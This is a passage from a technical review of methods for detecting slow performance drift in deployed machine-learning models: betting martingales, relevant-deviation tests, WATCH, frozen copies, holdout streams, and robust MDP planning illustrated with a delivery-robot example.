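All these run lengths assume that the operator knows the true baseline. In another of Knoth's examples, an EWMA chart uses a baseline and noise level estimated from 20 samples of five measurements each. This reduces the median time to a false alarm from 140 samples to 73. The slowest tenth of runs also take longer to detect a constant shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, at least 253 samples instead of 174.

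### Betting against a stable stream

The conformal martingales described earlier limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by betting on each new score's rank u, a number between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake k between −2 and 2 before seeing each rank. The new wealth is

old wealth × (1 + k(u − 0.5))

If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5 and the expected factor is 1 for any stake. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α at 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. Because the game is fair, a gambler who stops on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts.

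When errors become more common, high ranks do too, so a gambler who bets on high ranks grows richer. Ranking every score against the same stored sample keeps changed data out of the reference, but it makes the game slightly unfair. If the sample contains 9.7% errors when the true rate is 10%, new scores will rank slightly too high indefinitely, and a gambler who notices this can grow rich without any drift.

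Shaer and colleagues therefore charge a tax on every bet. The factor becomes

1 + k(u − 0.5) − |k|ε, with ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the size of the stored sample and δ is the chance that the sample is less accurate than ε allows. The tax cancels any profit that the sample's inaccuracy could produce. With α and δ both at 5%, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%. Shaer and colleagues also derive conditions under which the test is certain to detect a change eventually, with a limit on the expected delay. In their experiments, it was faster than the standard martingale if the stored sample had more than about 500 observations.

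For slow drift, the tax works like CUSUM's tolerance, except that the number of stored predictions determines its size. With 10,000 stored predictions, ε is 0.0136. The average rank rises by half as much as the error rate, so bets lose money on average until the error rate has risen by 2.7 percentage points. With 1,000, the error rate has to rise by 8.6 points.

In the running example, with 10,000 stored predictions, a gambler who knew when the drift would begin and always chose the best stake would reach 20 after about 6,600 predictions. By then the error rate would be 16.6%, and the classifier would have made about 220 excess errors, compared with 67 for CUSUM. The gap is partly because the tax protects against every possible distribution of scores, and partly because a bet on the average rank uses only about a quarter of the evidence in a stream of errors. The method is better suited to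 continuous scores, such as a classifier's confidence, which also need no labels.

### Predicting the next rank

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* avoids the tax by working out exactly how repeated use of one sample affects the ranks. If the sample has n values, they divide the scale into n + 1 slots. On a stable stream, the probability that the next score falls into slot j is

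(1 + number of earlier new scores in slot j) / (n + t)

where t counts the new scores, including the next one. With four stored values there are five slots, and the first new score has a one-in-five chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top slot, the chance that the second also does so rises to two in six, because the first result suggests that this slot covers a large part of the distribution. A gambler who bets against these probabilities plays a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies without a correction.

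The paper repeated nine simulations from Shaer and colleagues, including three with a steady drift. The new method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than theirs to detect 80% of the changes. The difference was much larger with small reference samples. With 20 clean images as the reference, the new method detected 80% of severe image corruptions within 28 images, while the taxed method had not reached 80% after 5,000. With 50 clean images, the new method needed 20 images and the taxed method needed 94.

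Both methods can miss a change that spreads scores out but leaves their average rank at 0.5. The predictive method can also bet on how far a score lies from the middle, and a version that splits its wealth between the two bets detected both kinds of change.

However, new data still affect the method's predictions even with a fixed sample. If the scores change at the start of monitoring and then stay the same, the expected profit per unit of stake shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t). With 1,000 stored scores, it has halved after 1,000 new scores and fallen by nine tenths after 9,000. While a steady drift continues, the scores keep differing from the predictions, as they did with a growing pool, but the signal fades once the drift levels off.

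The paper also proves a limit on every method that controls false alarms for all distributions. Such a method may never detect a change that is present from the first new observation, because further monitoring adds no data from before the change. With normally distributed scores, 100 stored observations and α at 5%, no such method can detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations more than 26% of the time. With 1,000 stored observations, the limit is about 94%. A drift that begins later is easier to detect in this respect, since the stable part of the stream supplies more old data.

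### A new gambler at every step

A taxed gambler who bets through a long stable period loses money, and one who has learned to bet almost nothing is slow to start again. Liu and colleagues found that Shaer and colleagues' detector took a median of 24 observations to detect a jump of one standard deviation if the jump came immediately, but 216 if it followed 4,000 stable observations.

Their solution is to divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, one of whom starts at every step. Each holds cash until its turn and then spreads its money over all possible stakes, so the successful stakes soon hold most of its wealth. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing on earlier bets. The shares must add up to 1, though, so late starters get very little. The share for step s is roughly 0.7/(s ln² s), which is less than a millionth for a gambler who starts after 10,000 predictions.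 To raise an alarm alone, that gambler has to multiply its money by about 24 million instead of 20.

Wealth grows exponentially when the bets are good, so the delay depends on the logarithm of the required growth, which rises only from 3 to 17. In the running example, with ideal stakes and 10,000 stored predictions, the delay rises from about 6,600 predictions to 9,700. By then there have been about 470 excess errors, seven times as many as with CUSUM. But this method limits false alarms over the whole life of the system, whereas CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually.

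Liu and colleagues tested three gradual drifts with 2,000 stored scores and 100 runs per setting. The table gives median delays, with drift rates in standard deviations per observation.

| Drift rate | Stable observations before the drift | New gambler at every step | Shaer and colleagues' detector | Standard martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| 0.015 | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
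| 0.03 | 0 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.03 | 4,000 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

The new detector's advantage comes almost entirely from handling the stable period better. The experiments also show why stakes should change during a gradual drift. With the slowest drift and no stable period, an imaginary gambler who kept the single best stake throughout needed 76 observations to detect the drift, compared with 65 for the real detector, because that stake suited the later, larger deviations but was too aggressive at first.

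Even the slowest of these drifts is 450 times faster than the running example. Its alarm came after 88 observations, when the mean had already moved by 1.3 standard deviations. For the classifier, a change of that size would be the whole rise from 10% to 50%. A slower drift should trigger an alarm after a smaller total change, but the experiments do not measure this, and Liu and colleagues' theory of the delay covers only a change to a fixed new distribution.

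For such a change, they also answer the question that Song left open, of how long a late change takes to detect under a lifetime limit on false alarms. The delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector that knows both distributions. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide the period between steps t and 2t into windows of d steps. There are about t/d of them.
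2. The false-alarm probabilities of all the windows add up to at most α, so at least one window has a probability of no more than about αd/t.
3. To detect a change within that window reliably, the detector needs enough evidence to overcome this very low probability, which is about ln(t/(αd)).
4. Each changed observation supplies a fixed amount of evidence on average, so the number of observations needed grows with ln t.

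On a slope, evidence grows with the cube of time, so the same reasoning suggests that the delay grows with the cube root of this logarithm. If the stable period lasts ten million predictions instead of 10,000, the required evidence rises by a little over half. This would lengthen the delay by more than half for a jump but by about 16% for a slope.

The method's running time grows slightly faster than the square of the stream's length, and its memory use grows with the square. Liu and colleagues' experiments on synthetic streams of 4,500 observations took about 3.5 hours on nine processor cores. A stream of millions of predictions would require grouping the predictions or using a simpler approximation.

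### How large a change matters?

Given enough data, a more sensitive monitor with a fixed reference can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which few operators would pay to correct. Controlling false alarms over the monitor's lifetime does not prevent this alarm, because the change is real. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that conformal martingales do not in general distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

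Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, asks instead whether quality has moved by more than a chosen amount Δ from its baseline. The test raises an alarm at time t when

|μ̃(t) − g| > Δ + c × SE, with c = (q + ℓ²)/ℓ

Here μ̃(t) is a smoothed estimate of current quality, g is the baseline, and SE is the standard error of the estimate, allowing for correlation between neighbouring observations. The factor c controls false alarms over the whole monitoring period. It depends on q, which is about 3 for a 5% false-alarm probability, and ℓ, which grows slowly as the period lengthens relative to the smoothing window. In practice, c is often between 3 and 4.

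The method estimates current quality by fitting a line to the data around t, once with a wide window and once with a narrower one, and combining the results to cancel most of the bias. A fitted line can follow a steady slope without the lag of a simple average. The theory assumes that quality changes smoothly, an assumption that suits gradual drift better than sudden failure.

Heinrichs proves that, as the data become denser, the probability of a false alarm during the monitoring period stays within the chosen level and the probability of missing a deviation larger than Δ goes to zero. In experiments on simulated and real data, the method detected relevant changes better than the benchmark methods and worked despite abrupt changes that broke the smoothness assumption. The method also raises alarms for improvements, since an unexplained improvement may deserve investigation.

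With Δ at five percentage points, the running example passes the limit after 5,000 predictions, while the average since deployment takes 10,000 to pass it. The alarm comes later because the estimate is noisy. A simple version that fits a line to the latest 5,000 predictions and requires a margin of four standard errors raises the alarm after about 9,200 predictions, when there have been about 420 excess errors.

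Δ depends on the harm that errors do and what it takes to correct them, so no statistical theory can determine it. A rise in the error rate that stops at 4.9 points never justifies an alarm, but causes 49,000 excess errors in every million predictions. A limit on total excess errors could cover this case, if the operator knows how many are acceptable.

### WATCH and a long series of mild shifts

WATCH, the monitor by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to identify which shifts it can safely adapt to. It runs two martingales. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks how poorly the model's predictions fit the labels. Only the second can raise an alarm.

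When the first martingale detects a change in the inputs, the second starts to reweight its stored examples. An example gets more weight if inputs like it have become more common. If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, the weighted ranks should look normal again.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' ages. Their simulations, averaged over 20 runs, gave three different results:

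- **More young adults arrive.** The stored data include many such patients, so WATCH adapts and raises no alarm.
- **Much older patients arrive.** The stored data have too few comparable patients to reweight, and WATCH raises an alarm.
- **A new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children.** The ages stay the same, but the predictions fit the outcomes less well. WATCH raises an alarm and attributes it to a change in the input-label relation.

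A long series of mild shifts could weaken this protection. Judging from how the weights work, if the inputs are normally distributed and their mean moves by m standard deviations, n weighted examples are equivalent to only about n × exp(−m²) unweighted ones. With 10,000 stored examples, that is about 3,700 after the mean moves one standard deviation, 180 after two, and just over one after three. Thirty shifts of a tenth of a standard deviation each could therefore leave almost nothing to compare new data with.

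WATCH might raise an alarm before then, because its weights would become inaccurate. But if the weights stayed accurate, WATCH would mainly lose sensitivity, because a change in the relation between inputs and labels would be harder to detect with 180 effective examples than with 10,000. An operator could guard against this by calculating the effective number of examples after each adjustment and requesting new labelled data when it falls below a minimum.

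WATCH can also make the opposite mistake and raise an unnecessary alarm. This can happen when the input martingale responds late to a slow but harmless shift, because the second martingale keeps using the old weights. WATCH also depends on correct labels, so it cannot detect a gradual change in the labelers' standards.

### Frozen copies, held-out cases and limits on total change

Operators can also add simple safeguards around an existing monitor, such as running a frozen copy of the launch version on the same inputs as the live model without acting on the copy's predictions. The live model can then adapt as quickly as necessary while CUSUM monitors the copy's errors. Minato and colleagues' experiments support the idea, since most changes became detectable again when the team switched off part of the forest's adaptation.

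In the running example, the copy's error rate would rise by the full 40 points even if retraining kept the live model's rate near 10%. CUSUM would detect this as quickly as if nobody had retrained the live model. The copy would also help in the earlier fraud example, in which 40% of the labels became wrong and the live model learned to match them. A copy with a true error rate of 10% would disagree with the labels 42% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated to the false labels. The operator would still have to find out whether the labels or the fraud had changed.

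Running a frozen copy of the model alongside the live one roughly doubles the computation needed for prediction, and measuring errors requires labels. Tracking how often the two models disagree doesn't require labels, and it shows how far retraining has moved the live model. Neither measure shows how the live model's decisions affect people, because the only outcomes available for evaluating either model come from a setting where people act on the live model's predictions.

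For that, the operator needs a held-out stream, a random share of cases that the model does not influence. Outside changes affect both the held-out cases and the rest, so a lasting difference between them suggests that the model is the cause. Unlike CheckerBoard, the test for performative drift described earlier, a holdout does not require deliberately wrong predictions.

In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival was 50% under the old policy and 40% under the new one. If half of the patients are held out on the old policy, the expected difference reaches four standard errors after about 1,600 patients. If a tenth are held out, this takes about 4,400 patients. By then, about 400 patients would have died under the new policy who would have survived under the old one, compared with 80 under an equal split. If the new policy had instead improved survival, the extra deaths would have been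 among the held-out patients.

A holdout works only if the model's influence doesn't spread to it. Hiding the housing forecast from a tenth of buyers in the same city would not help much, because they would still pay prices raised by other people's use of the forecast. The website would need to compare separate cities, which differ in other ways and provide fewer comparisons. When labels are unreliable, it is more useful to have experts relabel 500 random transactions a month without seeing the model's answers. At a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate would be accurate to within about 1.3 points, enough to notice the fraud model's decline.

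Finally, the operator can limit the total change since launch, as suggested earlier for systems that recalibrate. This needs no extra labels, because every update records the new baseline, threshold or forecast. For the exponential baseline that prevented a Page–Hinkley alarm, a ten-point limit on total change would raise one by the time the error rate was about 20%. For the housing website, a limit two points above the launch forecast would stop automatic updates after about 23 retrainings, well before the forecast approached 10%.

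Such a limit does not show whether the change is harmful or what caused it. If the operator approves the change after an alarm and measures the next allowance from the new position, successive changes can add up, as in bio-creep. Including the original launch values in every review shows the total change.

The table compares what each monitor needs and what it can still miss. A frozen copy, a small holdout and a limit on total change can each catch drift that the others miss, so an operator who can run all three gains more from doing so than from replacing one sensitive test with another.

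| Monitor | Labels | Stored data | Harm limit | Experiment | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend chart, CUSUM or EWMA on errors | Yes | A baseline; trend charts also need past observations | No | No | Drift that retraining or wrong labels hide; drift so slow that false alarms come first |
| Martingale with a fixed sample | Only if the score uses them | Preferably thousands of scores | No | No | Changes smaller than the sample's uncertainty, or ones that leave the chosen score unchanged |
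| Relevant-deviation test | Yes, for error rates | A baseline and recent data | Yes | No | Lasting losses below the limit |
| WATCH | Yes | Labelled examples | No | No | Possibly, changes in the input-label relation after many mild input shifts |
| Frozen copy | Yes, except for disagreement between versions | The launch model | No | No | Harm from the live model's own influence |
| Held-out stream | Outcomes in both groups | Records of who was in which group | No | Yes | Small effects, and influence that spreads to the held-out cases |
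| Limit on total change | No | Launch values | Yes | No | Changes in anything the operator does not record |

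## What does slow drift do to a cautious agent that plans with a set of models?

With the monitors discussed so far, an operator decides how to respond. An agent that plans its own actions can also prepare for change by choosing a plan that works acceptably in every environment it considers possible. Slow drift can move the true environment outside that set, and the data may take a long time to show it.

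### Planning for the worst case

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes R(π, P) for the return of policy π under transition probabilities P. In the robust version, the agent knows only that P lies in an uncertainty set 𝒫, and it solves

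max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>P ∈ 𝒫</sub> R(π, P)

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, which the agent can rely on as long as the true P is in the set. If the set is built from data and contains the true P with 95% probability, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. But this assumes that the agent will act in the same environment that produced the data.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross an icy ledge or take a detour. The robot earns 10 points if it crosses without slipping and loses 10 if it slips, so at a slip rate of q, crossing is worth 10 − 20q points on average. The detour is always worth 3.5 points. The robot's uncertainty set contains every constant slip rate from 5% to 30%. In the worst case, 30%, crossing still beats the detour, so the robot always crosses, with a guaranteed average of 4 points per trip.

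Now suppose the slip rate starts at 5%, rises by r = 0.00001 per crossing and stops at 35% after 30,000 crossings. During the first 25,000 crossings, the robot slips about 3,100 more times than it would have at the original rate, and the value of a crossing falls from 9 points to 4, but the robot's guarantee of 4 points still holds. After that, a crossing is worth less than the guarantee, and once the slip rate passes 32.5%, the detour is better. The robot keeps crossing because no model in its set has a slip rate that high.

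### When do the data contradict the set?

The robot could check whether any model in the set fits its last 1,000 crossings. It will find one as long as the slip rate stays below 30%. Even at 35%, the recent average is only about 3.4 standard errors above the nearest model's rate. With a threshold of four standard errors, the check would raise an alarm only if chance pushed the average higher, though that would probably happen within a few thousand crossings.

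A check on the full record can find a contradiction much sooner, because the set holds only constant rates. After about 5,900 crossings, when the slip rate is only 10.9%, the expected evidence for a rising rate over the best-fitting constant rate reaches 11.5, the level used earlier for one false alarm per 100,000 observations. The check has to use the order of the slips, because the average over the whole record is only 20% when the slip rate reaches 35%. The average does not pass 30% until the robot has made 90,000 crossings.

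| Crossings | True slip rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,900 | 10.9% | The full record contradicts every constant rate |
| 25,000 | 30% | The drift leaves the set, and the guarantee fails |
| 27,500 | 32.5% | The detour becomes the better choice |
| 30,300 | 35% | Evidence since the exit reaches 11.5 against the nearest member, 30% |
| 90,000 | 35% | The average of the full record passes 30% |

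Detection takes a long time after the true rate leaves the set because the rates just inside and just outside it are so similar. At a true rate of 35%, each crossing adds only about 0.0058 to the evidence against 30%, so even a sudden jump to 35% would take about 2,000 crossings to detect. A jump to 31% would take about 49,000. Under the gradual drift, detection takes about 5,300 crossings after the exit. By then the robot has slipped about 140 more times than the worst member of its set would predict.

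### Must the environment stay the same?

The guarantee may still hold despite the contradiction after 5,900 crossings, depending on whether it needs a constant environment or only one that stays within the range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey with the same main title as Grand-Clément's notes, credits Iyengar with naming these two readings static uncertainty, where the environment is one fixed member of the set, and dynamic uncertainty, where it can be a different member at every step.

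The difference often has no effect on the guarantee. A set is called (s,a)-rectangular if the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for other pairs. For such sets, Iyengar showed that the best worst-case return is the same under both readings. In the ledge example, if the robot always crosses, the worst case is a 30% slip rate every time, whether or not the rate can vary. The guarantee therefore already covers drift between 5% and 30% without an alarm, although an early warning could still be useful because the drift may continue.

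The two readings can lead to very different behaviour if the agent learns as it goes and the set isn't rectangular in this way. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. At each step, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the rewarding action is fixed, the agent can choose at random once, see the result and pick the rewarding action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, this gives a return of about 4.3. If the rewarding action can change at every step, past results don't help predict the next one, so the agent can do no better than choosing at random each time, for a return of about 2.4.

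Slow drift falls between these cases. Suppose the agent settles on the first action, and the chance that it leads to the reward then slowly falls from 100% to 0%. By the end, an agent that never checks again earns nothing, while one that still chooses at random earns half the available rewards. Static uncertainty allows a higher return, but the agent needs a way to notice when what it has learned is out of date.

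A set that allows change at every step can also be too pessimistic about slow drift. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its state stays the same, and it moves to one state with probability q and to the other with probability 1 − q, whatever its current state. With the same discount factor and a constant q, the return is at least about 5 out of a possible 10. If q alternates between 0 and 1, the agent changes state at every step and earns nothing. Slow drift in q can't reduce the return to zero in this way, because two successive draws from nearly the same distribution match at least about half the time.

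The dynamic reading also has a practical advantage. According to a passage from Iyengar in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), finding the best policy for the static model is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Iyengar therefore works with the dynamic model, whose value is a lower bound on the static model's value.

### A set that follows the data

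If the robot re-estimates its set from recent data, the set moves with the drift. Suppose the new set is the slip rate over the last 1,000 crossings, plus or minus four standard errors. At first it runs from about 2% to 8%. The average slip rate rises by one percentage point with each new batch of 1,000. The set extends at least 2.8 points to either side of its centre, so each new batch is consistent with the previous set.

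This protects the robot from the outdated limit of 30%. After about 22,000 crossings, when the true slip rate is about 27%, the upper end of the set passes 32.5% and the robot switches to the detour. A chance run of slips could make it switch sooner. The robot therefore stops crossing the ledge while a crossing is still worth about 4.5 points, and because it collects no more data there, it would not notice if the ice melted.

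The agent's guarantee has fallen from about 8.4 points per trip to 3.5 without any alarm. A moving baseline has the same problem, and the same remedy works here. An operator can record the guarantee after each update and compare it with a fixed minimum.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and Simão, 2022) presents a more refined method of this kind. The method represents each transition probability as an interval, updates the intervals with Bayesian inference, and can compute a robust policy at any time. It can adapt to changes in the environment and to new data that are inconsistent with an earlier model.

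A set of models estimated from recent data can also describe an environment that never existed. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, construct a case with two states and two actions in each. At any time, one action always moves the agent to the other state and the other leaves it where it is, but the actions swap roles from time to time. The agent almost always happens to try the action that currently does nothing. After 1,000 steps, it estimates from its data that one action changes the state about once in 251 attempts and the other never does. Changing state therefore seems to take about 250 steps, although one of the actions would have done it in a single step at any time.

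Their agent is optimistic and plans for the best member of its set, but even the best member is badly wrong here. They solve this by making the set wider than sampling error alone would require, so it can include environments closer to the true ones. For a cautious agent, widening the set has a drawback, because it can lower the worst-case return but never raise it. If the ledge robot had started with a set from 5% to 40%, a crossing would have been worth only 2 points in the worst case. The robot would have taken the detour from the start and given up 5.5 points per trip while the slip rate was still 5%.

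### Variation budgets

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes and colleagues, 2014) studies how much reward an agent must lose to drift while it learns. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The paper limits the total change in the expected rewards over all T steps to a variation budget, B. This change can happen steadily or in a few sudden shocks. Dynamic regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with one that always knows the best current action.

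The calculation resembles the earlier one for tracking an error rate. An agent that uses the latest W observations to choose among A actions loses about BW in total because its data are out of date, and about T√(A/W) because its estimates are noisy. Balancing the two gives

W ≈ A<sup>1/3</sup> (T/B)<sup>2/3</sup> and regret ≈ A<sup>1/3</sup> B<sup>1/3</sup> T<sup>2/3</sup>

apart from constants and logarithms. Cheung and colleagues confirm that this matches the best possible rate, which Besbes and colleagues had established. For a steady drift, B = rT, so the loss per step is of order r<sup>1/3</sup>, just as in the tracking problem. At r = 0.00001, r<sup>1/3</sup> is about 0.02, for rewards between 0 and 1.

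In an MDP, actions also affect which states the agent reaches, and the transition probabilities can drift as well as the rewards. Cheung and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total loss of order B<sup>1/4</sup>T<sup>3/4</sup>, multiplied by factors for the number of states and actions and for how long it can take to get from one state to another. For a steady drift, the loss per step is therefore at most of order r<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 0.06 before those factors. As in the tracking problem, slower drift causes less loss per step but more in total. If the same total drift takes 1,000 times as long, the total loss rises 100-fold at the bandit rate, and the MDP bound rises about 180-fold.

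An agent can adapt to slow drift without an alarm. According to *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026), Besbes and colleagues reached their near-optimal rate by restarting a standard algorithm at regular intervals. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic resets, sliding windows and gradual discounting of old data all achieve the best possible rate. But the agent needs to know roughly how large B is to choose the interval. Cheung and colleagues avoid this with a second learner, which tries different window lengths on successive blocks of time and favours those that earn more.

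*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks on changing websites, defines separate variation budgets for rewards and transitions. When it combines them, it multiplies the transition budget by the number of steps in a task, because a changed transition can affect every later step.

### Restarts triggered by detection

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use detection so that they don't need to know the budget. Their method, MASTER, runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of different lengths. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the reward the agent could earn. MASTER tests whether a copy has earned more than an earlier estimate and whether rewards have fallen short of the estimates, and it starts again if either difference is large enough. In theory, it achieves the best possible regret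 rate in many settings.

*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) examines the constants that such rates leave out. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences the tests measure can't exceed 1, but the thresholds are above 1 for realistic numbers of steps. For both tests to work, the agent must run for at least 1.24 billion steps, or about 39 years at one step per second. The paper's conditions imply that the second test alone would need at least about 80 million steps, far more than the ledge robot's 30,000 crossings.

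Until then, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound is larger than the total available reward for any run of up to 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps, so the bound gives no practical guarantee. In simulations by Gerogiannis and colleagues, methods that restarted after an alarm from a standard change detector consistently did better than MASTER. Those simulations used sudden changes separated by stable periods, which suit such detectors, so they don't show that the same methods would work for slow drift.

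Gerogiannis and colleagues also point out that if the environment never stops changing at a steady pace, even the best possible regret grows in proportion to time, so no restart rule can bring the loss per step down to zero. A probability can rise by at most 100 percentage points, so a steady rise can't continue forever. At r = 0.00001, it has to stop or reverse within 100,000 steps.

### Planning with a limit on the rate of change

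A cautious agent can use the slowness of the drift to narrow the set of models it plans for. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) assumes that the agent knows the current environment exactly and knows a limit on how fast it can change. The uncertainty set then contains only the current model for the present step and widens with each step into the future. The paper's algorithm, RATS, searches through possible sequences of actions and outcomes, assuming the worst change within the limit at each point.

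The test of RATS used a small grid with a bridge on either side of the start. The right-hand goal was closer, but either bridge could become slippery over time. RATS always moved left first, towards the more distant goal, because the route to the right was riskier if conditions got worse. A planner that assumed no further change always went right. That planner did better when only the left bridge became slippery, and RATS did better when only the right one did. RATS's results varied less, and it had the highest average return in the worst 5% of runs, beating even a planner that knew in advance how the bridges would change but maximised the average return.

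The search takes a lot of computation, because the tree could have about four billion end points with ten states, four actions and the six steps of look-ahead used in the experiment. The changes in the experiment were also fast and had a large effect within a few moves. At the ledge robot's drift rate, six steps of look-ahead would widen the set of models by only 0.006 percentage points. For slow drift, nearly all the protection would come from assuming that the agent receives a correct new model at every step, an assumption that removes the detection problem.

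Two papers from 2026 drop that assumption. In *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (Musavi and Ornik, 2026), the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from its own observations, which it can make only at certain times. It keeps all its old data, but its estimates can change between updates by no more than a known drift limit. Between updates, it continues with its old policy. The main part of the regret from these gaps is proportional to both the gap length and the drift rate.

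Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Robot Replan?*, ask how a robot should use a limited number of updates. One of their tests simulates a Mars rover whose wheels slip more or less often as the terrain and light change. The rover updates when a score based on the drift limit and the time since the last update passes a threshold, or when it has waited too long given how many updates it has left. This schedule did better than the others with the same number of updates, both in the simulation and on a small flying robot.

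The schedule doesn't depend on evidence of drift, so the agent can still update when drift is too slow to trigger an alarm. If the ledge robot's slip rate can change by at most 0.00001 per crossing, a measurement made 2,000 crossings ago needs an extra margin of only two percentage points. If the robot knows the slip rate is 5%, it also knows the rate can't leave the original set for at least 25,000 crossings.

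The result then depends on the assumed limit on the drift rate. Suppose the robot sets this limit at half the true rate and fits the most likely path to all 30,000 crossings. It would estimate a final slip rate of about 27%, which is below the true 35% and still inside the original set, so it would continue to cross the ledge. But the robot could detect the mistake from the full record. After about 10,000 crossings, when the slip rate is 15%, the expected evidence against every path within the assumed limit reaches 11.5. The robot could then raise the limit and recalculate its set long before the true slip rate reached 30%.
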